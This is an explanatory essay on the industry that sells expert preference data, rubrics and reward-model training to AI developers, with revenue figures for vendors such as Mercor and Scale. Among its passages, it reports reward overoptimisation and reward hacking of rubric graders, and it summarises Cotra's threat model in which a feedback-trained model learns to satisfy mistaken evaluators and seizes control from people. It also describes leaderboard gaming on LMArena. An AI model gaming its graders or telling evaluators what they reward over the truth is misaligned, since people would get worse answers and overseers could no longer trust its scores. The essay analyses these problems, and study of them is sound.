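# The industry for expert human preference data and what its growth reveals

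## What expert data is and how it trains a model

Expert data is material that people with professional or doctoral training make for companies that build AI models. It consists of tasks, written answers, comparisons between answers, and grading criteria. The buyers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They buy from data vendors, firms that recruit and manage the experts and sell what they produce. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 AI labs wanted doctors, lawyers and engineers both to teach models and to grade them.

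Spending on this kind of judgment has grown fast, and people disagree about what the growth shows. Developers may want ever finer signals of quality whether or not anyone can trust those signals, or they may be paying specifically for trustworthiness. The money may also have moved to tasks with answers a program can check, in which case expert opinion matters less than the sums suggest. Or the spending may show little either way.

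The importance of the data is disputed. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that data is the real driver of AI progress and that each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of experts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that spending was growing rapidly in the part of the market they studied. But they expect the cost of computing to far exceed it.

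### Post-training and the four products

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of medical and legal knowledge, but it may respond to a question with a list of further questions, because many web pages continue that way. Further training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer questions well. Developers use most expert data for post-training and some to test the finished model.

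Vendors sell four main products for this purpose. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, describes all four in a profile of the vendor Mercor. The simplest product is the written answer, in which an expert writes the reply a good model should give to a question. The developer then trains the model to produce similar replies. Early post-training relied heavily on such answers, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

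In a preference comparison, the expert sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes marking by how much. In Contrary Research's example, board-certified physicians would rank competing chains of clinical reasoning for a diagnosis. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a reason the method works so well. He also cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

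A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, written for one task, that a person or program uses to score an answer. Unlike a comparison, it records which parts of an answer were good. Fortune (2026) describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade financial memos and legal briefs that a model drafted. Rubrics averaged 29 criteria per task in a benchmark that Mercor built from professional tasks of one to eight hours each.

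The fourth product is the task for a reinforcement learning (RL) environment. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score, and an RL environment is a simulated workplace or problem set in which a model practises. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the task is to build a table of revenue by region from raw figures. A grader, which is whatever turns an answer into a score during training, compares the result with a reference solution. For software, the grader can be a program that runs tests on the code. No such program exists for a legal brief, so developers usually give the rubric to another language model, which judges which criteria the brief meets. *Autorubric* (2026) calls rubric scores interpretable, since anyone can read the criteria, but not verifiable in the way that a programmed check is.

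### From comparisons to a reward model

A model writes far too many answers during training for physicians to judge each one. Developers therefore use the comparisons to build a substitute, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The statistics behind it date from 1952. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains, the Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of pairwise choices into scores by assuming that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

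P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, so an expert should pick A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a score of 2.0 doesn't show that an answer is correct or safe.

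The developer fits the reward model so that its scores make the experts' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the expert's choice. If the expert picked A in the case above, the penalty is small, about 0.20. If the expert picked B, it is about 1.70, and the fitting procedure adjusts the model much more strongly to raise B's score and lower A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no expert has seen.

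Training a reward model loses some of what the expert noticed. In early work at Anthropic, people marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but Lambert notes that the researchers used only which answer was preferred when they trained the reward model. The model's single score also has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

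The training then runs without the expert. The model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and training too hard against it can raise the score while real quality stalls or falls. This problem is known as overoptimisation.

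### One task from start to finish

Suppose a physician writes this question. A 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She has a bladder infection, and her doctor is about to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Is there a problem, and what should the doctor do? The problem is that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, so her usual dose thins her blood too much and she may bleed.

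A model produces two answers. Answer A names the interaction between the antibiotic and the blood thinner and recommends a different antibiotic. Answer B says that antibiotics can affect blood thinners and suggests asking a pharmacist. The physician picks A, and the choice is added to the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the reward model already scored A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, training on this choice will change it very little.

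The physician also writes a rubric of five criteria, including one with a negative weight for dangerous advice. Later, the model being trained writes a new answer. It explains the bleeding risk, still recommends the antibiotic, recommends a clotting test on the fourth day, and lists the warning signs of a bleed. A grader, here another language model, marks each criterion yes or no.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
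|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends a different antibiotic | +4 | No | 0 |
| Orders a clotting test within three to five days if the antibiotic goes ahead | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells the patient to stop warfarin on her own | −6 | No | 0 |

The points add up to 5 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 10 out of a possible 14, so the score is 10/14, or 0.71. *EvoRubrics* (2026) calculates scores the same way, dividing the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the highest possible positive total so that scores from different rubrics are comparable. An answer that earned all 14 positive points but also told the patient to stop her warfarin would get (14 − 6)/14, or 0.57.

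In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 16 answers to each question, a grader scored them, and the training algorithm compared each score with the rest of the group. Suppose the same method is used on the warfarin question, and the 16 answers average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The answer that scored 0.71 is (0.71 − 0.50)/0.15, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the words of this answer slightly more probable and the words of below-average answers less probable. At this step, the physician's expertise affects the model only through the score.

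Training with rubrics does seem to work. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. A model trained with a grader that gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, while one trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%. Without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, so human expertise may matter more in the reference answers than in the criteria. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a data vendor, and a test that uses rubrics probably favours models trained on rubrics. Still, in a separate experiment, rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science exam, where that advantage shouldn't apply.

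### Fineness and reliability

The fineness of a signal is how small a difference in quality it is meant to register. A score out of 14 is finer than a pass or fail. Reliability is how far a judgment is both repeatable (other experts agree with it) and accurate (it matches the truth). A judgment can be repeatable but inaccurate, for instance if every expert in a field shares an outdated belief.

Developers want finer scores because of how the training algorithms work. Barber and Denain point out that algorithms of the kind Gunjal and colleagues used improve a model only by comparing its attempts at a question with each other. If all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A finer score keeps an easy question useful for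 longer because it still separates answers that would all have passed under pass/fail grading.

The same mechanism can amplify score differences that don't reflect real differences in quality, because the algorithm in its usual form rescales the scores within each group, as in the division by 0.15 above. If eight answers to the warfarin question score 10/14 and eight score 9/14, the rescaled scores are the same as if eight had scored 14 and eight had scored 0. The answer in the table earned 10. An answer that only explained the bleeding risk and switched the patient to a different antibiotic would earn 9, but many physicians would prefer it because it removes the danger instead of watching for it. The one-point difference would still push the model toward the answer that scored 10, arguably the worse one, as strongly as a 14-point difference would.

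The two properties can come apart in either direction:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | Scoring a calculated drug dose by its distance in milligrams from the correct dose | Rating the bedside manner of two nearly identical answers on a 100-point scale |
| **Coarse** | Pass or fail on whether an answer notices that warfarin and the antibiotic interact | A patient's thumbs up or down on whether a diagnosis is right |

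Rubrics can easily produce fine-grained scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse. Each criterion is coarse, but the four positive criteria in the warfarin rubric already allow thirteen different totals. Whether those totals rank answers correctly depends on the physician's weights and how they are combined. Adding up points is common practice, but Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, got somewhat better results with a method from exam scoring that treats the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality.

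It also depends on the grader. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents a failure it calls vacuous credit, in which graders give high marks on a criterion even though the answer contains none of the required information. In the warfarin case, that would mean awarding two points for a list of warning signs that the answer doesn't include. A long rubric with such a grader produces a fine-grained but unreliable signal, and a better physician would not fix it.

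Researchers can measure some grading errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares candidate graders with the majority vote of a reference panel on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and counts undeserved credit separately from credit wrongly withheld. This mainly tests repeatability, since the panel could be wrong too. An average score can also hide failures on individual criteria. *Autorubric* reports a small training run with expert-curated criteria in which the mean score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before falling back. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact remained unmet.

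The dispute over the industry's growth is about whether buyers want fine-grained judgments without making sure those judgments are reliable. This is hard to tell from the outside, because developers who care about both qualities order the same long rubrics from the same specialists as developers who care only about fine detail. Developers who also care about reliability will pay for a second physician to grade the same answer blind, a check of the grader against human experts, or enough repeated labels to settle a close comparison.

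## Who sells expert data, what they earn and what experts are paid

### From crowd work to specialists

Companies once bought most of their labelled data from crowds. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, researchers paid thousands of people pennies to label images of dogs and cats, according to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge. Scale AI later ran its own crowd platform, where workers labelled data for self-driving cars by drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Almost anyone could do these tasks, so the work went wherever labour was cheapest. The online magazine Sixth Tone reports that this kind of work pays cents per task, or a little more than a dollar an hour.

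ChatGPT, released in late 2022, increased buyers' need for expert raters. Contractors now rated whole answers, and as chatbots improved, a rater without medical training could no longer tell whether medical advice was good. The vendor Surge AI was already recruiting more selectively and paid around $30 an hour. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had seen careless labelling by underqualified workers while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, the firm won OpenAI as a client in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022.

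Demand for professionals became obvious in early 2024, when Scale asked Mercor, then a young staffing agency, to find it 1,200 software engineers. Frontier AI developers wanted to teach their chatbots to code, and Scale's crowd workers couldn't supply the training data. Some of the engineers then complained that Scale had missed payments, and Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody decided to sell directly to the AI developers. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor as one of the first data startups to recruit highly skilled American workers and pay them large sums. Most of its competitors, including Surge and Scale, have since done the same.

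Several of those competitors also started out in recruitment. Turing was a staffing agency until OpenAI approached it about training data in 2022, and micro1 began by finding software engineers for other companies. Handshake ran a job site for students. In 2024 its chief executive, Garrett Lord, noticed that data vendors kept asking for access to its users, and in early 2025 Handshake began selling expert data itself. It could reach 20 million alumni and graduate students at a time when qualified people had become hard to find, though it had no special skill in labelling.

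虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese business article, describes a Handshake page that features people with master's degrees, doctorates and professional experience in law, medicine, finance, engineering and chemistry. Other vendors have advertised for nuclear engineers and animal trainers. Surge promotes its Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and Mercor promotes its Goldman Sachs analysts. A few listings ask for something other than knowledge. TechCrunch found Mercor looking for a startup's co-founder or chief technology officer who could give it access to the company's working code.

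Crowd work continues. Chen says developers still buy the older kinds of data alongside the new ones. Uber bought a Belgian labelling startup in 2025 and planned to let its American drivers label data when they weren't driving. Even Mercor, which presents itself as a source of highly paid experts, had contractors analysing video content for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* covers a dispute after Mercor moved those workers to a different project. A vendor's total revenue therefore includes some work that required no degree.

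### What experts earn

Mercor's contractors earn about $85 to $95 an hour on average, and those in some fields earn $200 or more. In October 2026 PYMNTS reported that lawyers were paid $400 an hour. Mercor's average is about three times what Surge was paying and well over fifty times the roughly $1 that Sixth Tone reports for crowd work.

Most of this increase comes from a change in who does the work. A physician in the United States already has a well-paid job, so a vendor has to offer comparable pay for her to work evenings. The high rates show that developers are willing to pay specialists what they could earn elsewhere, but they aren't evidence that a physician's judgment is fifty times as useful for training a model as a crowd worker's, or that anyone has measured the difference.

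Contractors may also earn less than their hourly rates suggest, because projects can end at short notice and some contractors say they weren't paid everything they were owed. Scale and Surge both faced lawsuits in California in 2025 over unpaid wages.

### What the vendors earn

Nearly all data vendors are private and publish no full accounts. Some of the best figures come from documents obtained by The Information, a technology news site, and others come from chief executives announcing good news. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) relays a post by Foody about Mercor's revenue, and *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a similar statement from Snorkel AI's chief executive.

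Many of the numbers are run rates, meaning a firm's revenue in its latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing firm's run rate is much larger than its revenue in any year so far.

| Vendor | Earlier business | Revenue | Kind of figure | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Staffing agency | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Gross; leaked documents (The Information) | $10 billion, October 2025 |
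| Mercor | | $2 billion a year, June 2026 | Gross run rate; company statement (Riley) | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Handshake | Job site for students | Nearly $1 billion a year, 2026 | Gross run rate; two people familiar with its finances (The Information) | – |
| Surge AI | Data labelling | Over $1 billion, 2024 | Press report (*Feeding the machine*) | $15 billion, sought in 2025 |
| Scale AI | Labelling for self-driving cars | About $870 million, 2024 | Leaked documents (The Information) | About $25 billion, early 2025 |
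| Snorkel AI | Labelling software | $375 million a year, September 2026 | Run rate; company statement (Deutscher) | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |
| micro1 | Staffing agency | $100 million a year, 2025 | Run rate; press report (*Feeding the machine*) | $500 million, 2025 |
| Turing | Staffing agency | – | – | – |

These rows can't be used to rank the firms because the figures for Surge and Scale are about two years older than Mercor's, and both firms may have grown a great deal since. Scale had told investors to expect more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and fell about 15% short. In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) claims its highest revenue ever but gives no total.

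These figures are easily misreported, as Mercor's growth shows. The Information reported that the $614 million was 70% more than Mercor took in during all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $361 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, instead describes the 70% as growth over a year earlier, which would normally mean the first half of 2025. That can't be right, because Mercor would then have been earning about $60 million a month in early 2025, or $720 million a year, yet in September 2025 Foody announced a run rate of $500 million as a record.

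Mercor's $2 billion run rate implies revenue of about $167 million in June 2026. The rest of the $614 million averages about $89 million a month over the previous five months, so June brought in nearly twice as much as a typical month before it. Mercor's business may have jumped, or a few large orders may have happened to fall in June. The company expects a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which suggests that its managers think the jump will last.

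Handshake's growth looks even steeper. Its run rate from AI training passed $150 million in November 2025, and by January its gross run rate was $550 million, according to The Information. Either sales more than tripled in about two months or the two figures count different things. The second is quite plausible. If the $150 million was what Handshake kept after passing 60–70% of its revenue on to experts, its gross run rate in November was already $375 million to $500 million.

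### Gross and net revenue

Gross revenue is everything customers pay a vendor, including the part the vendor passes on to its contractors. Net revenue is what remains after the contractors' share. A software company has no such share, so its revenue is not comparable to a data vendor's gross revenue, though news reports often compare them.

Handshake pays experts about 60–70% of its AI revenue, 虎嗅网 reports. Mercor paid out about two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子.

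| Share paid to contractors | Paid out of $614 million | Left for Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $368 million | $246 million |
| Two-thirds | $409 million | $205 million |
| 70% | $430 million | $184 million |

So a company with $614 million in gross revenue had roughly $200 million to cover its own staff, its software and any profit. At the same ratio, the June run rate of $2 billion leaves about $670 million. The $20 billion valuation is ten times the gross figure and thirty times the net one. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), written in July while the valuation was still under negotiation, listed gross revenue among the details behind the headline numbers.

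Gross revenue better reflects how much developers spend on data, because they pay for the experts' time as well as the vendor's services. Net revenue is more useful for valuing a vendor's business.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. Paying experts a smaller share would raise the margin, but so would selling the same material more than once, because the expert is paid only once and each further sale is nearly all margin. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, citing Forbes, describes standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers.

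The contractors' share also gives a rough idea of how much expert time developers buy. Two-thirds of June's revenue is about $111 million. At $90 an hour, that pays for around 1.2 million hours, or the full-time work of fewer than 8,000 people. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Divided evenly among them, the June work would come to about fifteen minutes each. Most people in the network must therefore do little or no paid work in a given month, and the network's size is a better guide to how widely Mercor can search for a specialist than to how much data it produces.

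People who write rubrics told The Verge that a single one can easily take ten hours or more. An expert paid $90 an hour would earn $900 for ten hours' work, and if the vendor keeps a third of the price, the developer would pay $1,350. People in the industry say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. On these assumptions, an order of 100,000 would cost $135 million. Having a second expert spend two hours checking each rubric would add $27 million, or 20%. A company spending $135 million on rubrics could probably afford that if it thought the checks were worth having.

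### The size of the whole market

No good statistics exist on what developers spend in total. The most widely quoted estimate, from investors and industry insiders in *Feeding the machine*, is more than $10 billion in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. This implies something like $2 billion per company. That same autumn, Hovde (2025) estimated about half as much, roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab, in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

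Market-research firms' totals differ even more widely, and Mercor's figures show why. For 2025, an analyst could defensibly have recorded $500 million (September's run rate), $361 million (gross revenue for the year) or just under $100 million (what Mercor kept at a 27% margin). The largest figure is about five times the smallest.

Analysts also have to decide what belongs in the market. Scale's revenue includes software for governments and hospitals, and its data business now delivers recordings for training robots. Some totals include cheap image labelling, and some cover only the software that labellers use. Adding up vendors' revenue can count the same work twice, because vendors buy from each other. When Scale paid Mercor to find engineers and then sold the resulting data to a developer, the engineers' pay appeared in both firms' sales. If a developer hires its own physicians, no vendor's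 revenue includes their work.

The vendors' own figures suggest a lower bound for 2026. Mercor, Handshake and Snorkel together report run rates of about $3.4 billion a year, and Surge and Scale had combined revenue of about $1.9 billion in 2024. Even if neither Surge nor Scale has grown since, the five firms take in more than $5 billion a year, excluding Turing and dozens of smaller vendors. If the estimate of $10 billion for 2025 was about right, spending in 2026 is almost certainly higher, given how fast Mercor and Handshake have grown. If Hovde's lower estimate was closer, the 2026 total could still be under $10 billion. These totals include some data that isn't expert data in the strict sense, though specialists seem to account for most of the growth.

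### How buyers move between vendors

Frontier developers can easily change suppliers, and every major developer already uses several at once. The Information reports contracts ranging from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, often arranged by individual research teams. Anthropic has tried many different startups, while OpenAI buys through a central data team. A new vendor can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue and lose the business just as fast.

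The largest shift came in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. If they stayed, Scale's other customers would be sending their training plans to a company nearly half-owned by a competitor. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave because strategic and technical information might leak. Demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight, and demand for Turing's also surged.

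Scale lost less than this suggests. Three months later, its interim chief executive said the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to Scale AI's review of 2025, the data business did best in the second half of the year, after the Meta deal, and became profitable. The review also mentions over $1 billion in new business, but this includes software and isn't the same as revenue. It is unclear whether the returning customers buy as much as before.

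The episode makes it harder to infer total demand for expert judgment from a single vendor's growth. When Handshake's orders tripled, much of the money was spending that developers had moved from Scale. By every account total spending rose in 2025, but more slowly than Mercor's and Handshake's growth suggests.

In March 2026, Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which hackers get into a company through software or a supplier it relies on. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* notes unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Mercor's revenue shows little sign of the loss, since the $2 billion run rate is based on June, three months after the attack. In November, investors including Nvidia and Salesforce invested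 at twice the previous valuation.

Google planned to leave Scale, and Meta broke with Mercor, after threats to secrecy. An order for expert data can reveal a lot about a developer's model. A developer that commissions 5,000 tasks in tax law shows its vendor where the model is weak and what it plans to improve next. Sixth Tone reports that Chinese internet companies fear leaks for the same reason, and moved sensitive labelling work to inland provinces instead of sending it abroad. After the Mercor attack, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* predicted that developers trying to catch up, especially in China, would seek the stolen data.

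Data quality seems to have influenced spending less than confidentiality did. The heads of Surge, Mercor and Handshake all claim that Scale had quality problems before Meta invested, though as rivals they have good reason to say so. If they are right, Scale's customers tolerated the problems for some time but left within weeks when their secrets were at risk. This would fit buyers who care little about reliability, or buyers who discard bad data themselves and so don't need to change vendors over it.

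### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to the Forbes report that EconoTimes summarises. The sourcing is thin, because Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is roughly right, Chinese buyers account for about 5% of the $10 billion estimated for 2025. EconoTimes also covers a ChinaTalk investigation from November 2026 that linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, to work for Chinese labs, though the evidence was stronger for some vendors than for others.

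The founders of micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor for supplying Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian report from December 2026 that draws on Forbes. Mercor's chief executive confirmed the sales, put them at under 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At the June run rate, that is less than $20 million a year. If Mercor's figure and the Forbes estimate are both correct, nearly all of the Chinese money goes to other vendors.

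Mercor seems to want a larger share. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients, according to two people who know of the plan (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Local competition is growing too. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese vendor that investors valued at $1 billion on $30 million in orders, a far higher multiple than Mercor's.

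Developers on both sides of the Pacific buy expert data, which suggests that the practice isn't peculiar to a few Californian companies. This demand is weaker evidence that the data works, since developers who are behind may simply be copying the leaders.

### Appen and dependence on a few customers

Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the trade, shows what can happen to a vendor with few customers. It supplied crowd-labelled data, and about 80% of its revenue came from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon, so losing any one of them threatened the whole business. Its market value fell 97%, from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025. The Information has described Appen turning to Chinese model builders for new business.

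Demand for data kept growing while Appen collapsed. Its customers wanted different data or different suppliers, and Appen had few ways to keep them. A vendor's rise or fall is therefore poor evidence that developers have changed how much they value human judgment.

Mercor depends on a similarly narrow group of customers. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Foody has defended this concentration by comparing Mercor to the chipmaker Nvidia, which got 61% of its revenue from four customers. However, Mercor's customers already buy from its competitors, while Nvidia's have few other sources of comparable chips.

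The industry has so few buyers that its growth depends on what research teams at perhaps half a dozen companies choose to do. If those teams found a training method that needed fewer experts, revenue across the industry could fall within months. The teams also read each other's work and hire each other's staff, so the fact that they all buy expert data is weaker evidence of its value than if they had each decided independently.

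Mercor is responding by selling to ordinary businesses. Foody argues that every company will need to test and train AI agents on its own work, and Mercor plans to use the November funding to pay for this expansion. It forecasts that AI startups and large corporations will bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. In the first half of 2026, all its other customers together brought in about $55 million.

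## The view that developers want finer signals whether or not they can be trusted

The few companies that buy most expert data also compete with each other for customers, and one explanation of their spending starts from that competition. On this view, a developer can't afford to ignore any signal that might make its model slightly better than a rival's, even if nobody has checked the signal. The argument has four steps:

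1. A developer could use human judgment only to catch egregious failures, such as advice that would injure a patient.
2. A model that also trains on small differences in quality becomes a more useful product.
3. At least one rival will train its model that way.
4. A developer that holds back will lose customers, so each one trains on the finest signal it can buy, even where nobody can confirm that the signal is right.

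If this view is correct, spending on experts should rise as models improve, because the remaining differences between answers get smaller and fewer people can see them. Spending has risen, which supporters of the view would count as evidence for it.

### Using judgment only to catch egregious failures

In the warfarin example, a developer that took the cautious option would keep only the line of the physician's rubric that deducts six points for telling the patient to stop her medicine. It might add a line penalising answers that prescribe the antibiotic with no warning. Any answer that avoided both errors would pass. The answer that names the drug interaction and the vaguer one that suggests asking a pharmacist would get the same score, so training would favour neither.

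This has some appeal. Physicians probably agree more often on whether an answer is dangerous than on which of two sound answers is better. A finer score also keeps rewarding a model for looking better after it has cleared the bar, and sometimes the easiest way to look better is to hide a weakness.

But the model stops learning from a pass mark once every attempt passes, so the developer would have to improve it further with something else, such as experts' written answers or tasks that a program can check.

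Well before the data industry took off, researchers wanted human judgment to do more than rule out bad outputs. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems on a learned model of what users want. They treated "unacceptable outcomes", such as an email that a personal assistant should never write, as one problem among several. They also wanted "creative and brilliant solutions" like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which no human would have recommended. A program would have no reason to look for such a move if its judge only vetoed blunders. But a judge who scored every move for quality might well have marked Move 37 down, so finer human judgment could be wrong in exactly the cases where a model does best.

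Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, drew a similar distinction on Lenny's Podcast, in *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025). He said a search engine has to remove the worst web pages and also find the best ones. Surge does the same when it selects workers. A poem about the moon might pass a checklist by having eight lines and containing the word "moon", but Chen wants poetry that surprises and moves the reader. He admits this quality is subjective and hard to measure. He also sells it, so he would naturally prefer buyers who want more than a way to reject bad work.

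### Who holds the premises

Cotra states the competitive part of the argument most clearly in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), though the essay concerns a much larger danger than bad data. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on human feedback across many kinds of task until the model can do scientific research on its own, and argues that such a model would probably seize control from people.

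Cotra assumes that the company trains the most powerful model it can. She expects that if such systems are possible, someone will race to build them and everyone else will feel pressure to get there first. She says she assumes a race to see what would follow, not because it will necessarily happen, though she thinks it more likely than many safety researchers do. She also assumes that the model must always be able to earn more reward by delivering better results, "or else there would be no gradient pushing it to improve", which is also why a veto isn't enough.

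Cotra also expects developers to train on judgments that are sometimes wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s and the model had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would have earned more reward by not saying so. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers more careful and better-informed evaluators, which is roughly what data vendors now sell. She concludes that a capable model would still learn to satisfy the best evaluators the company could plausibly employ, including where they are mistaken. More elaborate methods, such as having models debate each other in front of a judge, might help, but she expects strong pressure to "cut corners" if they need more computing or data than plain feedback.

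Leike and colleagues had already noticed this pressure. They wanted a safe training method to be "economical", meaning it should cost no more and perform no worse than the alternatives, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build something less safe.

More recent writing on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked sites for discussing AI safety, extends the point to conceptual work, which is especially hard to judge. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the essay's author agrees with a commenter that the market will push developers to make AI good at conceptual work, since ordinary science needs it. However, the author adds that scientists can often test such ideas by experiment.

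None of these writers infers anything from the growth of the data industry, and nobody else appears to have published this argument. Leike and colleagues and Cotra wrote before vendors' revenue began growing rapidly. The argument has to be reconstructed from premises these writers stated for other purposes.

### What competition rewarded on LMArena

The best direct evidence that competition can reward an unreliable signal comes from LMArena, a public leaderboard previously called Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models.

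Leaderboard scores show differences too small to be reliable. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, a gap that means voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 52 times in 100. Four other models scored between them, so a customer looking at the ranked list would see the copies five places apart. The margin of error was around 20 points either way, and LMArena could fairly reply that no careful reader would rank one copy above the other.

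The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

A developer that can enter many versions and publish only the best can take advantage of this. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena allowed some companies to do so, and that Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. If the 27 had been equally good, and voters had measured each as precisely as Cohere's copies, luck alone would have made the top score about 20 points too high. The versions presumably differed, so Meta could also pick whichever had the habits voters liked.

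Training can produce those habits directly. With a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Some of the gain may be real, since LMArena's questions come from actual users. Still, a developer that judged its progress by the leaderboard would have greatly overestimated how much the model improved overall.

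Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known case. Surge AI, which has published a long attack on LMArena, says Meta tuned a version of the model specifically to do well there. When asked the time, this version produced bold text, emojis and several bulleted options instead of simply answering. Singh and colleagues point out that LMArena didn't guarantee that its voters saw the same model customers could use.

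Surge also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their bases are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

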